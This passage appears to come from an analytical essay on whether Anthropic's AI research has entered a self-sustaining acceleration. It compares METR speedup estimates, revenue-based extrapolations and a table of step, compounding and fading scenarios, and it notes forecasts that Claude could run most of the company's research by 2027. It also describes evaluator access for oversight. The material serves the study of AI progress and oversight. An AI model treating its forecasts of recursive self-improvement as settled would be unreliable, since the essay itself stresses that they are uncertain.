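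A speedup confined to Anthropic's newest internal models wouldn't appear in those data yet. The best public score could also grow faster without any company speeding up. Todd (2026) gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because the faster-growing company became a bigger part of it. Similarly, growth in the best public score could accelerate if the fastest-improving company took the lead. METR's estimate of 1.9 avoids this problem because it follows one company.

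In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam later examined how AI performs in real work. Inside OpenAI, the time horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts imply. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up most jobs because a program must be able to mark each answer right or wrong.

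This is a good reason not to treat AECI as a measure of general research ability, and METR limits its own conclusion to well-specified tasks. But Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Progress can also accelerate and still fall short of a very steep forecast. METR's evidence is better for judging whether Anthropic sped up between 2025 and 2026. Naam's is more useful for judging whether the speedup reaches the parts of research that nobody can grade automatically, and those parts may determine how long it lasts.

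### A step or a slope

Anthropic could make two years' progress in one year through either a one-time speedup or a self-sustaining acceleration. Giving everyone a much better tool could double the company's pace once, after which it would continue at the new pace. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even with the same staff and computers.

The table compares three ways this could happen. In the first, the pace doubles at once and stays there. In the second, it rises from the old pace at a constant percentage rate, reaches 3.5 times the old pace after a year, and keeps rising. In the third, it jumps to three times the old pace, then falls back to the old pace over the year.

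| Months since the change | Years of old progress: one doubling | Years of old progress: pace keeps rising | Years of old progress: pace jumps and fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

An estimate for the whole year with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish between these curves. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, which is weak evidence that the pace is still rising, but both figures are within the interval.

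Cotra writes in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The first two columns differ in whether it does. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Extrapolations like these depend heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in early 2028. Growth at a constant percentage rate would have reached 100 percent by November 2026, when METR was reporting that AI still worked mainly as an assistant. Even if the share approaches 100 percent soon, what happens next depends on the returns to research.

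Cotra's own assumptions don't clearly imply a self-sustaining loop. A tenfold labour uplift, with labour counting for half of research, makes research about 3.2 times as productive overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 index points apart, so the gain averages around 7 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires 15 percent per point. The newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average further. But the latest points may add more than the average, and the 15 percent threshold is uncertain.

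### What would tell them apart

The gap between the table's second column and the others grows quickly. By April 2027, eighteen months after the change, a pace that keeps rising would have produced nearly eighteen months' more progress, measured at the old pace, than a single doubling would. Dated scores for each new internal model could therefore settle within months whether the pace is still rising, provided the benchmarks can still measure the models. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

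Rising scores would not show what was causing them. If Anthropic uses the money from its stock market listing to buy computers faster than before, progress could keep accelerating without a self-sustaining loop. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need data on the growth of training computing power and the spending breakdown that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish. A company could find out more directly by holding staff and computers constant for some of its teams while giving them each new model as it arrives. The loop is sustaining itself if those teams keep speeding up from one model to the next, but not if each new model gives them a burst of progress that soon dies down.

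Results from outside the companies could provide a check on benchmarks. An August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, listed in METR's notes, uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether discoveries have become more frequent since language models arrived. An increase would not necessarily be due to AI, because people may find more just by spending more on the search. The records would be most useful for seeing whether AI's gains extend beyond benchmark tasks to new problems.

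The information may become easier to get. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had about as much access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If the reasons for the speedup don't fall under those categories, METR could publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from its first assessment.
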